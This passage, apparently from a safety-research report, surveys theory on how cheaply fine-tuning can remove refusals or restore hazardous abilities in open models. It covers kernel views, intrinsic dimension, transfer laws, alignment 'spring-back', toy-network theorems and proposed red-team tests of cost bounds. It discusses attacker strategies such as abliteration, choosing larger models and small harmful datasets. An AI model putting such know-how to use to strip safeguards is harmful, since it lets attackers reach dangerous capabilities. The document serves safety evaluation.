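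Limiting an attacker's budget also doesn't limit |Δ|, because the attacker can take larger steps at no extra cost or edit the weights directly, as in abliteration. The formula is only an approximation. To get a guaranteed bound, a developer would need the largest gradient anywhere between the old weights and the new ones, and nobody has a practical way to calculate that for a large model.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied when the straight line describes real fine-tuning. If the gradients also stay roughly constant during training, then training on an example b changes the output for a prompt a in proportion to

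K(a, b) = ∇f(a)·∇f(b)

K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much the two gradients point the same way. If the gradients for different harmful requests point in similar directions, that could explain why training on a few of these requests removes refusals of others.

They tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per category. On 12 of the tasks, a calculation using only the kernel did about as well as fine-tuning. On 8 of those, fine-tuning itself was also close to linear, by the lenient standard that a linear approximation recover at least half of the improvement. With 16 examples per category, the kernel reached 88.3 per cent on one task of judging whether film reviews were positive, against 89.0 for fine-tuning, but only 56.0 per cent on sorting questions by type, against 80.3.

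Malladi and colleagues suspect that poor prompts explain the failures (the prompt for sorting questions was just a colon). Their main theorem assumes that the ability is latent, meaning that an infinitely wide pretrained model could already do the task perfectly with a suitable prompt. The theorem explains why eliciting a latent ability takes only a small change to the weights, but it doesn't apply to missing abilities.

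They also prove that LoRA with a high enough rank has almost the same kernel as full fine-tuning. A test with LoRA should therefore be good evidence about full fine-tuning too, but the theorem supports this only where fine-tuning is close to linear.

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, do not assume that the pretrained model can nearly do the task. They extend the linear view to networks with attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate distant words. Apart from logarithmic factors, the approximation error shrinks with the square root of the network's width, so quadrupling the width halves the error. They also prove that, if training stops at the right moment, the mean squared error after N examples is at most of order 1/√N. This is again a ceiling on the error, and it guarantees success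 with enough examples. The proof assumes that the kernel can express the whole difference between the pretrained model and the target, which excludes tasks that require the model to develop new features.

### How many directions a task needs

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), the researchers count how many independent directions in the space of weights a task requires. They restrict fine-tuning to

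θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those d numbers over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension, d₉₀, is the smallest d that reaches 90 per cent of the score from full fine-tuning.

| Model | Spotting paraphrases (3,700 examples) | Spotting duplicate questions (363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
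| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

A couple of hundred numbers is remarkably few for models with hundreds of millions of parameters. Donoway and colleagues' later experiments with small numbers of trained parameters point to the same conclusion. The 90 per cent standard makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, though. If full fine-tuning scores 85 per cent on a test with two options, the target is 76.5 per cent. Guessing already scores 50 per cent, so the restricted model needs only 76 per cent of the improvement over guessing.

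Aghajanyan and colleagues measured d₉₀ repeatedly while pretraining a model and found that it kept falling, although the pretraining did not include the tasks. d₉₀ was also generally lower in larger models. These results count against both claims because they suggest that progress in pretraining makes models easier to redirect.

They also derive a guarantee for training restricted in this way:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + a term of order √(d/m)

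where m is the number of training examples. For RoBERTa-Large and the paraphrases, √(207/3,700) is 0.24. With the full number of parameters in place of 207, the term would be in the hundreds, which is meaningless for an error rate. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so 0.24 is only a rough guide, but the comparison helps explain why a huge model can learn from a small dataset without just memorising it. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theories of language models, describe a 2025 guarantee by Zakerinia and colleagues that uses the number of bits needed to encode the trained models. If several tasks share structure, the code is shorter and the guarantee is stronger.

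A low d₉₀ on a hazardous task would be strong evidence of a latent ability, but a high d₉₀ is weak evidence that the ability is missing, because random projections give only an upper limit on the true dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues think the true dimension is probably much lower and say that computing it exactly is intractable. A tester must also fine-tune the whole model successfully before finding d₉₀, and if that run raises the score above T, it has already refuted the ability claim.

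### Pretraining as extra data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, express the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained some models only on Python code, and pretrained others on ordinary text before fine-tuning them on Python. They then asked how much more Python a model without pretraining would need to predict code equally well. They call this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

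D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those for vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about as much as a short book. Then

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38

= 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

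Pretraining was therefore worth about 475 times the Python used for fine-tuning. In the paper's graph of this case, the figure is about 1,000, so the fitted formula can be off by a factor of two even within the measured range.

The benefit per character shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows. With 3 million characters, D_T rises by only about half, to 215 million, and the multiple falls to 72. Hernandez and colleagues estimate that making the model ten times as large helps about as much as using a hundred times as much fine-tuning data. An attacker with little hazardous data could therefore compensate by choosing a larger open model.

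The content of the pretraining data also matters. When half of it was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the example above, this raises D_T to about 545 million characters, nearly four times the earlier figure, even though Python was deliberately left out of the pretraining data. If a developer filters out one dangerous subject but keeps related ones, the related subjects should similarly reduce the amount of data an attacker needs, and the law offers a possible way to measure by how much.

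The law stops holding when fine-tuning data is plentiful. Small pretrained models then did worse than models trained only on Python, as if fine-tuning couldn't fully undo the effects of pretraining on their weights. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. It doesn't protect against attackers, because anyone with that much data could train a model from scratch.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) prefers a formula that keeps the two kinds of data separate:

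loss = (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining (plus one), f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants to be fitted, including new values for α and β. More pretraining shrinks the A term towards zero but leaves G unchanged. If G is large, pretraining can't replace data about the task. With A = 9, G = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, even unlimited pretraining multiplies the value of each fine-tuning example by at most ((9 + 1)/1)² = 100. A developer would want G to be large for hazardous tasks, and could estimate it from a series of smaller models.

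Neither formula gives a lower bound on the data needed. Hernandez and colleagues used training settings chosen for other purposes, and a better method might need less data. They measured only how well models predicted Python, so the formula doesn't show when a model's programs start to work. They are also unsure whether it carries over to supervised training or reinforcement learning.

### Why safety training might spring back

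The transfer laws apply to learning something new. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of how a model loses what it has learned, which bears on the refusal claim. The theory starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression that also underlies EDL. A model of limited size can't compress all its training data perfectly, so it does best overall by favouring the largest datasets.

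They consider a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, a small one used for safety training, and a still smaller one that someone adds later. As the added dataset grows, the model compresses both of the earlier ones less well. Their theorem gives the ratio between the two rates of loss:

rate of loss on the safety data ≈ k × rate of loss on the pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the safety dataset. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same pull acts on both, and the weaker one stretches more.

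Olmo 3 had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion tokens of later training, so k, the ratio of the two, would be about 130. Only part of the later training concerned safety, and if that part were a tenth, k would be about 1,300. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so these values are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. They are still consistent with the experiments in which a hundred examples removed refusals and left exam scores almost unchanged.

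The same reasoning would explain why unlearning, which is also a small amount of training on top of a large amount, is easier to undo than filtering.

Ji and colleagues report that when they fine-tuned models to undo their safety training, its effects faded quickly at first and then more slowly as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

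The theory makes assumptions that real training doesn't meet. It treats the model as compressing all three datasets at once, whereas a developer trains on them one after another, and the most recent data has an outsized effect. It also assumes that the added data is unrelated to the other two datasets, so it can't explain why ten harmful examples did far more damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo than a whole collection of harmless instructions. The theory also doesn't cover abliteration, which changes the weights without training data.

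### Theorems about very small networks

Theorists have recently proved more exact results about networks simple enough to analyse completely. The simplest is the diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input number by two weights in succession and adds up the results. Each input counts as a feature, and the product of its two weights determines how much the network uses it. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but it learns in a way that resembles how larger networks learn.

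*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives which solution the network reaches when many would fit the fine-tuning data. That solution depends on the size of the weights before pretraining, the balance between the two layers, and the size of the output weights when fine-tuning starts. These settings lead to four regimes.

| Regime | Pretraining affects the result | Fine-tuning selects a small set of features |
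|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | no | yes |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | yes | no |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | no | no |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | yes | yes |

"Lazy" networks behave as the straight-line theory predicts, while "rich" ones develop features suited to the task. The rich regime is most useful when a new task needs some of the features from pretraining, and starting the earlier layer at a smaller scale helps a network reach it.

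The theorem assigns a penalty to each feature, and training settles on the solution with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the starting scale is 0.01, the layers are balanced and the output weights start fine-tuning at zero. A feature used at strength 1 then has a penalty of 0.23 if pretraining used it at the same strength, and 1.81 if pretraining didn't use it. The network can learn the new feature, but fine-tuning favors old ones whenever they fit the data.

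Whoever does the fine-tuning sets the output weights at the start, and so controls part of the penalty on learning new features. A developer may therefore not be able to ensure a high penalty through its own choice of settings.

Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, come closest to a formula for the cost of an attack. A task depends on s of the d possible features, and pretraining has missed m of them. If the features it did find are all relevant and have the right sign, and the data contains no noise, fine-tuning finds the exact answer from a number of examples of order

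s + m × log d

With d = 1,000,000 and s = 100, the formula gives 100 examples when no features are missing, about 170 when five are missing, and about 1,480 when all are missing. The network has to search the whole million only for the features it lacks, which corresponds to the difference between eliciting and teaching. But the formula gives only a sufficient number of examples, up to a constant factor.

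*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) gives a stronger result on new features. It studies a two-layer network that is nonlinear because each neuron outputs zero for negative inputs. Pretraining has taught the network m features, and the new task needs one more. The paper proves that fine-tuning finds the new feature and leaves the old ones intact. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs to the network, regardless of m. The same number of examples isn't enough when training starts from random weights.

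This counts against the view that fine-tuning only reuses what pretraining provided. It also means a model can lack an ability and still need much less training to learn it than an untrained model would, because the other features are already in place. An inability argument that shows only that something is missing therefore doesn't explain most of the training needed.

The proof assumes favourable conditions: the output weights adjust infinitely faster than the others, a spare neuron has weights close to zero, the inputs are random numbers, and the features are at right angles to one another. Boursier and Flammarion note that updating both layers at the same speed can damage the old features.

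These networks are very different from language models. They have no attention or word order, and the researchers know every feature because they wrote the list. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so nobody can fill in s, m or d for a task like designing a weapon. Anguita and colleagues found that their initial settings also mattered in image classifiers and in small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on modular arithmetic. The theorems establish that certain things can happen, but they don't give the amount of fine-tuning needed to make them happen in Llama or gpt-oss.

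### A theory of average cases

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that work of this kind will grow into a real science, which they call learning mechanics. Their evidence includes solvable toy networks, simplified limits such as infinite width, and simple empirical laws, the same kinds of result as those above. They point out that researchers can record every weight and gradient, so training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because any of it is hidden.

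They make fairly modest claims about safety. Governments find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and a theory that identified the important variables could help with oversight and control. They also hope such a theory would support research into models' internal mechanisms, and list rigorous foundations for AI safety work among their goals.

They acknowledge two common objections, that a fundamental theory is impossible and that it is unimportant, and concede that theory has so far had little influence on everyday practice. Gan and colleagues seem more cautious. They say that the understanding of language models is still at an early stage, think that the models' size and unexpected behaviours make it difficult to develop a single framework, and list mathematical bounds on safety guarantees among the open problems.

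Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of average behaviour more than rigorous bounds on the worst case, which is a problem for the two claims. A theory of averages could be very useful to a company that sells fine-tuning and wants to know how much a typical customer's data will reduce safety. But an attacker isn't typical and looks for a method that works unusually well. Good attacks are also handcrafted, and Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many handcrafted cases.

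### What a bound would have to supply

A usable theory has to produce a number that is certainly, or at least very probably, no higher than B*. It must cover every training method, use only quantities a developer can measure, make predictions that others can test, and hold for models larger than those tested.

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum over all methods | Floors for simple statistical problems | A floor for language models |
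| Measurable inputs | Gradients, intrinsic dimension, transfer constants | A formula that turns them into a minimum cost |
| Advance predictions | Forecasts of data needs and of important neurons | Forecasts of the cheapest attack |
| Validity at larger scale | Laws for average performance | Evidence that a floor keeps its form |

Lower bounds that hold for all methods are possible in principle. For the regression problem that Declèves and colleagues start from, statisticians have proved that when nobody knows in advance which features matter, every method has at least a certain error on some target. That isn't quite what a safety case needs, because an attacker has one particular target, which might be an easy one.

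Information theory provides another kind of floor. Suppose the missing knowledge amounts to H bits, and the model's weights already contain I bits about it. To recover all of it reliably, any procedure has to get at least

H − I bits

from somewhere else, whether it uses supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or editing. If H is 1,000 and I is 400, an attacker must supply 600 bits. If his only source is a laboratory test that shows success or failure, each test provides at most one bit, so he needs at least 600 tests. At $500 each, they would cost $300,000.

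A useful bound would take this form, but it would have obvious gaps. Someone who finds the knowledge in a document gets the 600 bits, or 75 bytes, without further effort. Knowledge that follows logically from ordinary science doesn't count as missing, even if working it out would take years of computing, because information theory doesn't count computing time. The lower bound for such knowledge is therefore zero. As with unlearning, nobody can calculate I for a real model.

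The measurable inputs are better developed. A developer can compute gradients for a few hundred examples or fit a transfer law on small models. EDL, like intrinsic dimension, gives an upper limit on what the model needed, but none of these methods yet leads to a lower limit.

### Testing a bound before relying on it

Model organisms allow a fairer test of a proposed bound than waiting to see whether a real attack succeeds, because researchers know which abilities they hid or left out. One team could prepare models in which an ability is present behind a password, suppressed by unlearning, or absent because of filtering. A second team would apply the theory behind the bound to the weights and publish the minimum amount of fine-tuning needed for each model. A third would then try to bring out or teach the ability with less.

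A single successful attack that cost less than the predicted minimum would refute the prediction. A theory that always predicted a minimum of $0 would pass this test, so the predicted minimums also have to be reasonably close to the costs of the cheapest attacks found. If the predicted minimum for a filtered model were $50 and the cheapest attack found cost $200, a developer could use the prediction. The models tested should include some with natural abilities that a separate team has already brought out and kept secret, since deliberately planted abilities may be unusually easy to bring out.

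Some researchers already make related predictions. One method uses 32 examples to forecast how much data a harmless task will need. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, predict which neurons will matter after fine-tuning. They train the model briefly on 1 per cent of the data, with much smaller updates than usual, and extrapolate from the direction the weights move. Their predictions improved the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and they tested the method on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

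Chen and colleagues warn that when a task is entirely new to a model, the neurons that seem relevant before fine-tuning can differ drastically from those that matter afterwards. This is a problem for any bound based on the released weights, because an auditor who inspects only the original model could find no trace of an ability and learn little about how easily someone could teach it. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a short training run, but the run predicts only where the model will change, not how well it will perform or how much the training would cost.

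Even a bound that held on small models could fail on large ones. Hernandez and colleagues found that their law fitted models across four orders of magnitude in size, which is encouraging, but the law covers only one pair of data types and describes typical results. Two trends are also unfavourable for developers. As models grow, their intrinsic dimension falls, and they seem to revert more strongly to their behaviour before safety training.

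If a model ten times larger needs only a hundredth of the data, a minimum of 100,000 examples for a 7-billion-parameter model might fall to 1,000 for a 70-billion-parameter model. To extend a bound to the larger model, researchers would have to predict this decline from smaller models, publish the predicted minimum, and then run attacks on the larger model to test the prediction.
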